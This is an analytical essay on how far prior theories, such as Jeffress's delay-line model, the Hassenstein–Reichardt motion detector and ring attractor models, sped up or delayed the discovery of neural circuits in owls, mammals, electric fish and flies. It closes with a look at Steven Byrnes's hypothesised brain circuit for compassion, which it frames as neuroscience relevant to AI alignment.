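Konishi began looking for auditory receptive fields because he had just been recording visual ones. His memoir brings up Jeffress's theory only later, in its account of the nucleus laminaris, where he writes that the circuit "resembles the famous model" and that his group published papers to show how their findings were consistent with the model. This reads like a comparison made after the discovery. Some of the papers in his bibliography fit that reading, such as one from 1995 on how the owl's timing neurons respond when the sounds at the two ears are only partly alike.

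The group's early mistakes also suggest that it was not working from Jeffress's diagram. His circuit takes ongoing timing as its input, but Konishi concluded in 1973 that owls did not seem to use phase, and he and Knudsen later assumed that owls timed the starts and stops of sounds. They also began with a loudspeaker in open space, which changes timing and level together. Anyone setting out to test Jeffress's model would probably have varied timing alone from the start, as Moiseff and Konishi did later.

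The theory may have been more useful once the group began studying the nucleus laminaris. The title of Carr and Konishi's 1988 paper already refers to "axonal delay lines". To show that axons act as delay lines, an experimenter has to compare when impulses from one ear arrive at successive points in the nucleus. Konishi's analogy with vision doesn't suggest this measurement, but anyone who had seen Jeffress's diagram would think of it at once.

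The group had reasons besides the hypothesis for taking the earlier steps. It was tracing the pathway back from the midbrain, so it would have reached the nucleus laminaris anyway. It had also already found one map, which was reason enough to look for another.

Konishi wrote the memoir about 20 years after these experiments, and he may have left out an influence that seemed too obvious to mention. Accounts of his colleagues don't settle whether he did. The University of Maryland's *Catherine Carr* page describes her work with Konishi as research on "coincidence detectors and their delay line inputs", but anyone would describe it that way once the answer was known. People Behind the Science's *Dr. Catherine Carr* (2024), the notes to a podcast interview, mentions her move from electric fish to hearing but not Jeffress. That omission means little, because the notes are for a general audience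 and don't explain why she chose particular experiments.

In *Mark Konishi, Pioneer of Studying Behavior’s Neural Basis, Dies*, Yeager quotes Konishi's friend Fernando Nottebohm as saying that Konishi picked his direction "based on his curiosity". That fits the origin of the project, but Konishi could still have used Jeffress's theory once he got to the right nucleus.

So if the theory saved time in the owl, it probably did so between 1981, when the group knew that owls used ongoing time differences, and 1988. The length of this period is not the amount of time saved. If work took *t* years with the theory, and the theory made it go *k* times as fast, the saving was

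*kt* − *t* = (*k* − 1)*t*.

Suppose the theory doubled the speed of the work (*k* = 2). It would have saved seven years if it helped throughout the seven years, but only two if it helped just in the two years between the 1986 map and the 1988 paper. Nobody knows *k*, and the memoir gives no way to estimate it.

### What else the owl work needed

Konishi needed a steady supply of owls, and he credits his breeding pairs with making all later laboratory studies of barn owls feasible.

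The species also mattered, because a barn owl's timing neurons work at high frequencies. A 5 kHz neuron's firing falls by half when the ITD is 50 µs from its best delay, whereas a 500 Hz neuron's firing falls by half at 500 µs. An experimenter can therefore locate the peak of an owl neuron's curve much more precisely and see an orderly gradient of best delays more easily. Konishi had picked the owl for its hunting, years before anyone knew this about its neurons.

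The experiments also needed equipment that didn't exist in 1948. Moiseff and Konishi had to shift the sound at one ear by as little as 1 µs without changing its loudness. Moiseff, who joined the laboratory after Knudsen left for Stanford, could program computers and build digital instruments. A colleague's postdoctoral fellow had programmed the laboratory's first computer, a PDP-11, for one of the behavioural experiments.

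Konishi had no grant for the search for receptive fields, so money could easily have been a problem. He writes that he never found out who paid for the rail that carried the loudspeaker around the owl's head. He and his colleagues also needed usable recordings from the nucleus laminaris, where it was hard to keep recording from a single neuron.

The theory was the first of these requirements to be available. The owl colony came in the late 1960s and early 1970s, the soundproof chamber at Caltech about a year after Konishi's arrival in 1975, the digital instruments by 1981, and the single-neuron recordings later in the 1980s. The equipment and recordings therefore probably determined the date of the discovery more than the theory did, though the theory may still have been necessary.

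### The case that the theory cost time in mammals

McAlpine and Grothe describe Jeffress's model as dominant enough to count as "the paradigm". If physiologists already believed they knew how the circuit worked, they had less reason to test it. Four parts of the research on mammals support this criticism, some more strongly than others.

The clearest example is the assumption that every frequency band contains the same range of best delays. The guinea pig group said that virtually all models of low-frequency hearing with two ears tacitly assumed this, and wrote in 2001 that no earlier study had tested it directly.

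The test didn't require a new technique. For each neuron, the group played noise at 51 different ITDs, usually with 20 bursts of 50 milliseconds or 3 bursts of 320 milliseconds at each. The first version adds up to

51 × 20 × 0.05 s = 51 s

of sound, not counting the pauses, and the second to about 49 seconds. For all 520 neurons, this is a little over seven hours. Yin and his colleagues had published similar measurements, with noise, from the cat's inferior colliculus in 1986. Collecting enough neurons would have taken years, as it did in Nottingham, but a laboratory could have started at least 15 years before the result appeared. The guinea pig group had itself reported in 1996 that best delays shortened as best frequency rose, in neurons that otherwise behaved as Jeffress's model predicts.

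The neglect of delay lines and the map is weaker evidence that the theory discouraged testing. Joris and Yin found it surprising that both had received "little experimental attention" by 2007. But looking for either requires recording or tracing axons in the medial superior olive, where experiments are difficult. Physiologists may have avoided the work for that reason, rather than because they thought they knew the answer. The difficulty doesn't explain why they neglected the range of best delays, which they could measure in the midbrain.

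Some of the reasoning was also circular. According to McAlpine and Grothe, the evidence for delay lines in mammals rested largely on neurons' sensitivity to ITD. But any source of internal delay would produce this sensitivity. Someone who had never seen Jeffress's diagram would have been less likely to make this mistake.

Contrary results were also in print for decades. Stillman's kangaroo rat study appeared in 1971. Crow, Rupert and Moushegian (1978), in *Phase locking in monaural and binaural medullary neurons*, reported recordings from the kangaroo rat's hindbrain, much closer to the place where signals from the two ears first meet. Harper and colleagues reanalysed these data, in which most best delays were out of range, in 2014. A 1985 review had also suggested that the slopes of the neurons' curves might matter more than the peaks.

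It is unclear how much the theory contributed to the neglect of these results. Kangaroo rats have small heads and unusual ears, and a physiologist could reasonably have treated them as an exception. Findings in the owl then made Jeffress's theory look stronger. Grothe and Pecka write that researchers widely assumed birds and mammals had inherited the same neural processing for sound localization. They reject that assumption. After 1988, generalizing from the owl contributed at least as much to the mistake as having a theory did.

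The last example is inhibition. Anatomists described the inhibitory inputs to the gerbil's medial superior olive in 1992, but physiologists didn't publish the experiment that blocked them until 2002. Jeffress's circuit uses only excitation, so it gave nobody a reason to test inhibition. Grothe and Pecka point out that researchers could have started from the lateral superior olive instead. Its neurons compare excitation from one ear with inhibition from the other, and those tuned to low frequencies also respond to ITD changes of microseconds. Someone who began there would probably have considered inhibition first. But later recordings cast serious doubt on the idea that inhibition sets the delay, so an earlier start might only have led to the same argument ten years sooner.

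### Does theory-led research miss things?

In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman (2021) used computer simulations to study whether scientists should use theories to choose their experiments. The simulated scientists tried to describe a data set with many dimensions by sampling one observation at a time. Some chose experiments close to earlier results that their theory explained well, and others chose experiments close to results it explained badly. A third group chose experiments where two scientists' theories disagreed, a fourth looked for observations unlike any it had made before, and a fifth chose at random.

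Across 9,060 simulations, the simulated scientists who chose their observations at random developed the most accurate theories. Those who tried to confirm their theories developed the least accurate ones. Their theories fitted their own data better than the random group's theories fitted theirs, but they had mostly sampled the parts of the problem that were easy to explain. The random group was at least as accurate as the others at every stage Dubova and colleagues checked, from 50 observations to 300, so its advantage was not just a result of having more time.

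The guinea pig study partly resembled the random strategy, because the group had not selected its neurons to test the range of best delays. The neurons came from three years of experiments on various questions about hearing with two ears. When the group pooled the data, it found a pattern that narrower studies had missed.

But the simulation is a poor model of the owl work. Its theory-led scientists are designed to stay close to observations they already have, while Jeffress's theory described an arrangement of axons that nobody had yet looked for in an owl. Every simulated experiment also takes the same resources, but Konishi had few owls and his electrodes usually failed after a few neurons. The opposite criticism, made in an essay in The Transmitter, is that scientists who measure first and think of hypotheses later end up with "random walk science" because there are so many possible experiments.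 Working that way would have been a serious problem in the nucleus laminaris.

### The reply that precision exposed the error

Defenders of the theory can reply that the guinea pig result was striking only because the model was precise. The standard models assumed the same range of delays in every frequency band, so a graph of best delay against best frequency showed that something was wrong with them. Without that assumption, the graph would only have described some neurons. Likewise, the kangaroo rat's long best delays are odd only if best delays are supposed to match the directions of sounds.

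This is a good reply, but it explains why the result was convincing, not why it came when it did. The model predicted which best delays an animal should need as precisely in 1978 as in 2001, and the kangaroo rat recordings already contradicted it. A vaguer theory might have lasted even longer, but people find the errors in a precise theory only when they compare it with the data.

The two-channel hypothesis shows how an explicit theory can lead to new experiments. If the brain judges direction by comparing activity in its two sides, tiring one side should move the point at which they balance. A long sound on the left mainly excites the right side of the brain, so after it ends, a sound from straight ahead should seem to come from further right. Grothe and Pecka describe listening experiments that tested this and found the shift. They also describe recordings in gerbils that traced a possible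 cause to a feedback circuit, which makes neurons in the medial superior olive fire less after high activity. A peak-based place code gives no obvious reason to expect the shift, so researchers who considered only that code would have been slower to look for it.

This suggests that the problem in mammals was more the lack of a rival theory that physiologists took seriously than the existence of a theory. Van Bergeijk had published his version of the two-sided comparison in 1962, before physiologists first recorded ITD-sensitive neurons in the cat. If they had taken both theories seriously, they would have had a reason to compare the slopes of the neurons' curves with the peaks, which they could have done using recordings they already had.

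### What it would take to know

To measure how much time Jeffress's model saved in the owl, we would need to know how long the same laboratory would have taken without it, using the same birds and equipment. Notebooks, letters and grant applications from 1981 to 1988 could provide part of the answer. The model probably shaped the experiments if these records show that the group planned to measure axonal delays before it saw the map, but probably didn't if the comparison with Jeffress first appeared in a draft of the 1988 paper.

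Even proof that Konishi's group used the theory wouldn't show that it saved much time. Someone might have thought of the idea soon after seeing the data, as Partha Mitra later did with multiplication. Jeffress's idea might have been as easy to reinvent, since its ingredients were familiar by the 1940s and he had put them together without seeing the circuit. But Konishi's group studied owl hearing for years before it realized that owls used phase, so people don't always find the right idea at once, even with good data.

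The work on mammals still needs to be compared with a field that had the same tools but either no dominant theory or two competing ones. It would also help to know whether anyone proposed the 2001 test earlier and had a grant application or paper rejected, or whether nobody thought of it. A rejected proposal would be direct evidence that belief in the model delayed the work. If nobody thought of the test, belief in the model might be the reason, but so might the number of other things to measure.

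The closest substitute is to compare other circuits, such as those of electric fish and flies, including some that researchers found without a theory like Jeffress's. The comparison would have to allow for differences in the animals, the tools, and the number of people working on each problem. It would also have to include failed searches, which a list of known circuits leaves out. If ten laboratories used a theory to look for circuits that weren't there, they could have wasted more time than the theory saved the one laboratory that succeeded.

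## Electric fish and flies: circuits found with and without a prior theory

Three other circuits allow a rough comparison with the work on owls and mammals. One lets some electric fish avoid interfering with each other's signals. Another lets flies detect movement, and the third lets them keep track of which way they are facing.

| Circuit | Explicit hypothesis | Main findings in neurons | Years between |
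|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming avoidance in electric fish | 1978–1980, from the fish's behaviour | 1980–1988 | Up to 10 |
| Motion detection in flies | 1956, from a beetle's behaviour | 2013 (which cells), 2022 (how they multiply) | 57 and 66 |
| Heading in flies | 1995–1996, from recordings in rats | 2015 (the ring), 2017 (a test of the model) | About 20 |

### Electric fish: a rule worked out from behaviour

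Weakly electric fish find objects in dark water by producing an electric field and sensing how nearby objects distort it. *Eigenmannia*, a South American species, produces a steady signal of a few hundred cycles per second. If a neighbour's signal has nearly the same frequency, the two alternately reinforce and cancel each other, which can hide the distortions. In 1963 Watanabe and Takeda reported that the fish shifts its frequency away from such a signal. Later researchers named this the jamming avoidance response. Kramer (1987) recounts that the response grew stronger as the two frequencies came closer and failed only when they were almost equal.

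To shift its frequency in the right direction, the fish must know whether its neighbour's is higher or lower. Walter Heiligenberg and his colleagues tested whether it finds out by comparing the signal in the water with the command from its pacemaker, the group of brain cells that sets the rhythm of its discharge. They used a drug that silences the electric organ but leaves the pacemaker running, so they could replace the fish's signal with an artificial one and still measure its response. In 1978 they reported that the fish responded correctly even when the artificial signal was out of step with the pacemaker. The receptors in its skin must therefore supply all the information it needs.

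That information lies in how the strength and timing of the combined signal change together. Let Δ*f* be the neighbour's frequency minus the fish's own, and *a* the strength of the neighbour's signal relative to the fish's. If *a* is small,

change in strength ≈ *a* cos(2πΔ*f t*),

timing lead ≈ *a* sin(2πΔ*f t*),

where the lead is an angle in radians. If the neighbour's frequency is higher, the combined signal runs late while it is getting stronger and early while it is getting weaker. If the neighbour's frequency is lower, the reverse is true. So the fish should lower its frequency in the first case and raise it in the second.

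The fish still needs something to measure the lead against. In 1980 Heiligenberg and Joseph Bastian stimulated different parts of the body separately and found that the fish compares the signal's timing in one area of skin with its timing in another. Areas that the neighbour's signal affects more also influence the response more, so the fish shifts the right way overall. Carr, Heiligenberg and Rose (1986), in *A time-comparison circuit in the electric fish midbrain. I. Behavior and physiology*, report that it detects timing differences as small as 400 nanoseconds. For a 400 Hz signal, this is

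2π × 400 × 0.0000004 ≈ 0.001 radians,

so a neighbour's signal about a thousandth as strong as the fish's own would be enough to produce it.

Given the rule, the group could look for neurons that compare timing between two places on the skin, and for others that combine the result with changes in strength. It published recordings of midbrain neurons sensitive to timing in 1980, the same year as the skin experiments. By 1986 it had traced the timing signals to small cells in one layer of the midbrain. Deeper cells distinguished higher frequencies from lower ones, but a change in the neighbour's orientation could reverse a cell's preference, so the fish had to pool signals from many cells. In 1988 the group described neurons close to the pacemaker that each indicated the correct direction.

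Heiligenberg had much less theory to start from than Konishi, since nobody had proposed a circuit for the fish like Jeffress's. He and his colleagues did compare the fish's task to detecting visual motion, for which a model already existed. But the rule came from experiments on the fish, and the same laboratory then used it to choose what to record. The rule was a computational hypothesis stated only a few years before most of the circuit was known.

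The African fish *Gymnarchus* evolved its electric sense independently but uses the same rule as *Eigenmannia*. It compares timing in the hindbrain, whereas *Eigenmannia* does so in the midbrain. A researcher who assumed the two fish were alike would have predicted the rule correctly but looked for the circuit in the wrong part of the brain.

Catherine Carr studied this timing circuit in the fish before she and Konishi described the owl's delay lines. Someone who had traced timing signals to the cells that compare them might well have looked for a similar circuit in the owl's nucleus laminaris without having heard of Jeffress. But the fish's cells compare signals from pairs of places on the skin, so they wouldn't have suggested a row of graded delays.

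### Fly motion detection: a model without a method

A single light receptor can't detect which way an image is moving, because the light reaching it brightens or dims in the same way for either direction. In 1956 Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed a solution based on how a beetle turned in a spherical maze while patterns moved around it. Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019) describe the model in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*. It takes signals from two neighbouring points, delays one and multiplies the two. A mirror-image unit delays the other signal instead, and the detector subtracts one unit's product from the other's.

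For moving stripes, the light at each point rises and falls in a regular cycle. Let φ be the phase difference between the two points, τ the delay, and ω 2π times the number of cycles per second. On average, one unit gives ½cos(φ − ωτ) and the other gives ½cos(φ + ωτ). The difference is

sin φ × sin ωτ.

Reversing the motion changes the sign of φ and therefore of the result. The formula has the same form as the difference between the two sides of the brain in the two-channel code for sound. It also has the same problem with phantoms as the owl, because the result has the wrong sign when the phase difference is between half a cycle and a full cycle.

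The actual model delays one signal less cleanly than this, by smoothing it over time, but it still responds best at one flicker rate whatever the width of the stripes. Wider stripes therefore have to move faster to produce the strongest response. Borst and colleagues value the model highly because its predictions are exact and surprising. Horace Barlow and William Levick later proposed a rival model after recording from the rabbit's retina. In their model, a delayed signal blocks the response to motion in the wrong direction. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* contrasts this with the 1956 model, which it describes as strengthening the response to motion in the right direction.

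In the 1970s physiologists found large neurons in flies that behaved much as Hassenstein and Reichardt's model predicted. These neurons pool signals from wide areas of the visual field, so the motion detectors had to lie earlier in the pathway, among cells too small to record from with the electrodes of the time. Anatomists had drawn most of these small cells but could only guess what they did. *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway* points out that recordings from neurons later in the pathway left too many models open. Borst and colleagues write that the search for the detectors made little progress for decades.

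It restarted when geneticists learned to switch chosen genes on in single types of fruit fly neuron. Researchers could then silence one cell type at a time, or make its cells glow when active. In 2010 a group including Borst silenced two types of cell near the eye. Blocking one weakened the large neurons' response to brightening, and blocking the other weakened their response to darkening. In 2013 the group imaged two types further along, called T4 and T5. T4 cells responded to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and each type had four subtypes, each responding to a different direction. Silencing both types stopped the large neurons from responding to motion and the flies from turning with a moving scene.

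According to *From Photons to Behaviors*, research on fly motion detectors since 1956 has been a search for the neural counterparts of the model's parts. The theory set this goal but had little effect on how soon researchers reached it. Anatomy and chemical labelling of active tissue had already pointed to T4 and T5. Anyone with the new tools could have measured these cells' responses to a moving pattern and found that they responded most strongly to one direction, even without knowing the model.

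The theory mattered more for the next question, how a neuron multiplies. A map of the synapses onto T4 cells in *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for ‘ON’ motion detection* (2017) was compatible with both models. In 2018 *A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision* proposed that a T4 cell approximates multiplication when excitation arrives just as inhibition stops. The inhibition works by opening channels that let current leak out. As a simplified example, let *e* be the strength of the excitation and *i* that of the inhibition, and set the cell's ordinary leak to 1. The voltage, as a fraction of its maximum, is

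*e* ÷ (*e* + *i* + 1).

With *e* = 1 and *i* = 2, it is 25 per cent. Removing the inhibition when *e* = 0 produces no voltage. Removing it when *e* = 1 gives 50 per cent, twice the sum of the two separate effects.

Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, tested this by recording from T4 cells and their inputs in living flies. One input, Mi9, inhibits T4 in the dark and stops when light reaches it. As a bright edge moved in the T4 cell's preferred direction, the cell's electrical resistance rose to about 147 per cent of its starting value just before the voltage rose, as expected if the leak had closed. They then removed the receptor for this inhibition. When the edge moved 60 degrees away from the preferred direction, normal T4 cells gave 73 per cent of their best response, while the altered cells gave 90 per cent. Flies with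 the altered cells also had trouble keeping a dark bar in front of them as they walked.

Recordings tested this proposal only four years after it was made, whereas the cells were not identified until 57 years after the 1956 model. A theory could lead quickly to an experiment once the tools existed.

The finished circuit combines features of both models, because T4 cells strengthen signals from motion in one direction and suppress signals from motion in the other. It also handles brightening and darkening largely in separate channels, while the original 1956 model multiplied them together. If a moving pattern switches between light and dark at each step, people and flies respond as though it were moving backwards. Researchers took this as evidence that the brain multiplied brightening and darkening together, but later simulations and experiments with silenced cells showed that separate channels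 could produce the same effect. As in mammalian hearing, a model's success had led researchers to treat an ambiguous result as support for it.

### The heading ring: a rat theory tested in flies

In 1984 James Ranck reported neurons in rats that fire when the head points in a particular direction, wherever the rat is. He, Jeffrey Taube and Robert Muller described them fully in 1990. The cells keep working in the dark, so the brain must be able to store a direction and update it as the animal turns.

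In 1995 and 1996 several modellers, including William Skaggs, David Redish and Kechen Zhang, proposed networks that could do this. They pictured the neurons in a circle, ordered by the direction each prefers, though the rat's cells aren't physically arranged this way. Neurons close together excite one another and inhibit those further away, so one group stays active after its input has stopped. During a turn, other connections pass the activity to the next neurons round the circle.

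In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman imaged neurons in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the fly's brain, while flies walked on a ball inside a virtual scene. A single patch of activity moved around the structure as the fly turned. The patch followed landmarks, kept tracking the fly's turns in darkness and stayed in place when the fly stood still.

Seelig and Jayaraman wrote that the activity and the circular anatomy suggested the ring models. They had already studied visual neurons that feed into this structure, so the theory wasn't their only reason to image it. But the theory did shape the experiment that followed. If neurons across the ring inhibit one another, two patches of activity shouldn't last at the same time. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim, Jayaraman and their colleagues used light to create a second patch elsewhere on the ring. The original patch disappeared,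 and the new one persisted and moved much as a natural one would. The same year, two groups described neurons that shift the activity around the ring in either direction when the fly turns, a role that the models had included.

Researchers waited 20 years partly for the same genetic and imaging tools that the motion work needed. They also needed a different animal, because nobody could have seen the ring in the arrangement of a rat's neurons. Of the three cases, this one is closest to the owl, where an unusually orderly anatomy also made a theoretical circuit visible.

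### What theories are for

These cases are hard to score as simply right or wrong, because Hassenstein and Reichardt's 1956 model was wrong in several details and still useful. Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*, suggest judging theories as tools for solving problems. They call a theory descriptive if it characterizes what happens, mechanistic if it explains how parts produce it, and normative if it explains why it is useful. The category depends on how the theory is used. Hassenstein and Reichardt's model began as a description of a beetle's turns and became a hypothesis about mechanism when physiologists looked for the cells. Jeffress's model was mechanistic from the start, and Harper and McAlpine's argument about the best arrangement of delays was normative.

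The fish rule carried over to a second species better than Jeffress's circuit did, partly because it described a computation that different wiring could carry out. Jeffress's diagram specified the wiring, which made it more useful to anatomists studying an animal with that wiring but more misleading when the animal's wiring was different.

Marder's *Theoretical musings* gives an example of theory correcting this kind of mistake. She and Scott Hooper had found that a rhythmically active neuron sped up when they removed the neighbours electrically connected to it. When Tom Kepler's first simulation showed the opposite, she told him he must have made an error. Further simulations showed that either result was possible, depending on the currents in the cell, and experiments on another type of neuron later matched Kepler's first result. Marder also says that an early model of how neurons regulate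 their own activity prompted experiments that people might not otherwise have done, even though its details weren't correct.

The Transmitter's essay on theorists and experimentalists is less optimistic. It names only two areas where theory has strongly guided experiments: dopamine's role in learning from reward, and the parietal cortex's role in decisions about what an animal perceives. In a 2020 dopamine study, the essay's author and colleagues designed paths through a virtual-reality track so that two theories would predict different results. This used theory much more directly than anything in Konishi's account of the owl map. The example comes from the author's own work, though, and two areas may be an undercount, since the 2017 ring experiment and the 2022 T4 recordings also tested explicit models.

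The essay also argues that the main obstacle in neuroscience is conceptual, because researchers don't know which computations to look for. That fits owl research before 1981, when Konishi's group hadn't realized that the birds used phase. But it fits research on fly motion vision poorly, because researchers there had an exact account of the computation for half a century and lacked a way to record from the cells.

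In *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette objects to judging theory only by the experiments it produces. He argues that theorists can make progress without new data because biological theories have to fit many known facts and also explain what the system is for. The simulations that he and his colleagues used to compare ways of reading the timing neurons are a fair example. They showed that a two-channel readout would fail in an owl, which was useful to know even though it did not shorten anyone's experimental work.

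### The theories nobody remembers

Researchers found the circuit in all of these cases, which is why the cases are well known. Levenstein and colleagues expect theories that don't improve to end up in the "dustbin of history", and Marder notes that the dead ends behind a theory may not be visible once the answer is clear.

Leaving these failures out of the count could make a large difference. Suppose that scientists propose 20 circuits and four of them turn out to exist. If each correct proposal saves ten years of work and each wrong one wastes three, the total is

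(4 × 10) − (16 × 3) = −8 years.

Someone who knew only about the four successes would count 40 years saved. The ratio between these invented numbers matters more than the numbers themselves, and it depends heavily on how long people take to abandon a wrong idea. In the electric fish, a few behavioural experiments showed that no comparison with the pacemaker was needed. In mammals, researchers assumed for decades that every frequency band had the same range of best delays.

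The record may also be biased because a laboratory that finds a circuit without a theory has good reason to mention any older model that resembles the result. Readers may later assume that the model led to the discovery. The 2015 ring paper and the owl papers could both be misread this way.

A fairer count would start with the theories. Someone could take every circuit model published in a few journals in, say, 1995 and find out how many led to an experiment, how long the tests took, and how many laboratories pursued an idea that failed. The count would need to run for a long time, because physiologists largely ignored van Bergeijk's two-sided comparison for nearly 40 years, and a survey that stopped in 2000 would have listed it as a failure.

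## 2022 to 2026: stating the hypothesis first in brain research for AI alignment

Some researchers hope that neuroscience can help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want. People often care about one another's welfare for its own sake, so something in the brain must produce that motive, and AI designers might be able to use a similar mechanism. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has proposed a brain circuit that could produce it. Nobody has found the circuit or ruled it out, so people can still judge the hypothesis without hindsight.

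In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes urged neuroscientists to figure out as soon as possible how human social instincts work. He offered his own answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint whose third version appeared in May 2026. The web version, which he first posted in 2024, describes the circuit step by step.

### The learning and steering subsystems

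Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, learns during the animal's life. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify its circuits. It produces innate reactions, and the rewards and penalties that shape what the rest of the brain learns. For example, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by making the animal feel hungry, rewarding it for getting food and reducing its fertility.

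Byrnes thinks that compassion and the desire for admiration also start with innate circuits, but they are harder to explain. If an acquaintance says something about politics that implies you are stupid, the remark stings, yet its meaning exists only as a pattern of activity in your cortex, built from things you have learned. Your genes can't have specified which cortical neurons should set off the reaction. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, after a question in cognitive science about how symbols come to refer to things.

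His solution relies on groups of neurons that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. If a spider runs across the floor, an innate detector in the brainstem responds to the movement and makes you jumpy. Meanwhile, one of these groups, probably in the amygdala, receives signals from the cortex and learns which of them go with feeling jumpy. Later, the word "spider" is enough to set off the reaction.

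A standard rule for this kind of learning is

change in *w* = η × (*s* − *p*) × *x*,

where *x* is the activity of one cortical input, *w* the strength of its connection, *p* the predictor's output, *s* the reaction that actually occurred, and η the learning rate. If η is zero, the predictor still works but stops learning. Byrnes's account of compassion depends on this.

### A circuit for compassion and spite

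The circuit has to respond to what somebody else feels. The cortex learns concepts such as stress partly from your own body, and a predictor learns to associate the concept with real stress. If your boss looks stressed, the same concept becomes active and the predictor responds, even though you are calm.

If the predictor went on learning at such moments, it would soon lose this ability. Take a connection with a strength of 1, an input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Each time Zoe is stressed and you are not, *s* is zero and the connection loses a tenth of its strength. After ten such occasions, with nothing to restore it, its strength is

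0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Byrnes therefore proposes a signal in the steering subsystem that switches on when you see, hear or think of another person. The signal briefly turns your attention away from your own bodily sensations, and the predictor learns only while you attend to those sensations. For a fraction of a second, the brain can then treat the predictor's output as the other person's feeling without changing the connection.

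Two more signals determine what happens next. One represents how far you regard the person as a friend or an enemy, and the other is arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram, but a formula captures the main idea:

reward = arousal × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure.

Friendship and pleasure can each be positive or negative. A friend's displeasure is unpleasant and an enemy's is rewarding, so one circuit produces both compassion and spite. If friendship is 0.5 and pleasure is −0.8, a boss who causes an arousal of 0.9 gives a result of −0.36, while a neighbour who causes 0.3 gives −0.12.

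Byrnes also uses this circuit to explain why people want to be admired. The circuit responds strongly when someone makes eye contact with you, and they are usually thinking about you at that moment, so you would learn to want people to be pleased with you in particular.

Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings. He describes the specific circuits for social instincts as speculative and "oversimplified at best".

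### What would count against the circuit

The framework's clearest restriction is on social instincts, which Byrnes argues can react directly to what another person seems to feel, but not to what that person sees or thinks, because the steering subsystem has no innate signals for another person's sight or thoughts. A group of cells in the hypothalamus that tracked what another animal could see, regardless of what that animal seemed to feel, would be evidence against this claim. The experimenter would have to exclude cases where the other animal was looking at the subject, since Byrnes allows for an innate detector of eye contact.

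The brain should also contain a signal for thinking of another person. Byrnes suggests finding an innate face detector, tracing its axons and studying each target in turn. The right target should respond to the sight, sound and smell of another animal alike. If none did, that would cast serious doubt on the proposal, although the signal could be spread over several cell groups. A more demanding test would be to switch on the right cells artificially, which should briefly weaken the influence of the animal's own bodily sensations on its cortex.

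Other predictions would be easier to test, but the results would be less conclusive. For example, people who are hard to arouse, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion, because only strong signals such as eye contact would activate their circuit. Byrnes hasn't checked this prediction and says many other factors could affect the result.

Rats help each other in some experiments, and in a 2014 study they freed trapped rats only when they were on friendly terms with them. Byrnes accepts an explanation simpler than the circuit, that rats make a certain squeak when happy and other rats find it rewarding. If rats worked as hard to hear a recording of the squeak as they do to help a real companion, there would be little reason to think they read each other's feelings.

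Some evidence supports the wider framework. An essay in Asterisk cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes expects most of the innate complexity. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, much as separate predictors would require. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird has memorized, and this feedback stops when the bird sings to a mate. These findings make it more plausible that innate circuits train the rest of the brain in many specialized ways. But many other circuits would fit them as well as the compassion circuit does, and correlation models of human hearing left Jeffress's delay lines in a similar position.

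### How the hypothesis compares with Jeffress's

| Feature | Jeffress's model | Byrnes's compassion circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable input | ITD, in microseconds | What another person seems to feel, with no agreed measure |
| Defined output | Position of the most active neuron | Reward or penalty, with no scale |
| Named elements | Delay lines and coincidence detectors | Detectors, predictors, a friend–enemy signal and arousal |
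| Predicted layout | Neurons in order of best delay | None |
| Species | Humans, though the best evidence came from owls | Humans, possibly rodents |
| Place to record | Where signals from the two ears first meet | Perhaps the medial preoptic hypothalamus |

The missing layout may be the most serious gap. Carr and Konishi could look for axons that delivered impulses later and later along a row of neurons, but Byrnes's hypothesis predicts no such pattern. He says that the signal for another person's pleasure might come from one group of cells, from two groups that inhibit each other, or from no separate group at all. This makes the hypothesis more like the electric fish's rule than Jeffress's diagram. It could still be correct if the wiring turned out to be unexpected, but an anatomist could see the circuit and not recognize it.

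The input is also harder to control. Moiseff and Konishi could shift the timing of a sound at an owl's ear by 1 µs without changing anything else, but nobody can change how pleased Zoe seems to an observer by a known amount without also changing her face, her voice or the situation.

Jeffress's and Byrnes's hypotheses are more evenly matched on where to record than the table suggests. Jeffress's circuit implied a site, but physiologists had to find out which nucleus it was and in which animal they could record from it. Byrnes has at least named candidates. He expects many of the predictors to be medium spiny neurons, a common cell type in the striatum, and he assigns arousal to the locus coeruleus, a brainstem nucleus of about 30,000 neurons in humans. His guess about the signal for thinking of another person is much less specific, since he would also accept other parts of the hypothalamus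 or brainstem.

One of Byrnes's simpler sketches, from 2022, looks more like Jeffress's model. Newly hatched geese learn to follow whatever suitable object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching, usually their mother. Byrnes proposes that an innate visual detector in the optic tectum trains a predictor during those hours, and that the predictor then permanently stops learning. An experimenter can control what the gosling sees and when, measure what it follows, and look for the teaching signal in a known part of the brain. Byrnes offers the sketch as an exercise and says he hasn't read enough of the literature to know if it is right. But a test would examine the same kind of predictor and the same control over learning that his theory of compassion requires, in an animal whose brain activity physiologists can record.

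### How a stated question could save years

The steering subsystem contains hundreds of small cell groups, and physiologists have yet to measure most of them. Suppose there are 200 and that each takes one laboratory a year to study. Checking them all would take 200 laboratory-years. If a hypothesis reduces the list to ten and has a probability *q* of including the right one, the expected cost of trying those ten first is at most

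10 + (1 − *q*) × 190.

With *q* = 0.5 this is 105 years, so a hypothesis that is as likely to be wrong as right could still save nearly half the work. The saving depends on whether the laboratories can recognize the right cells and whether they move on when the ten candidates fail.

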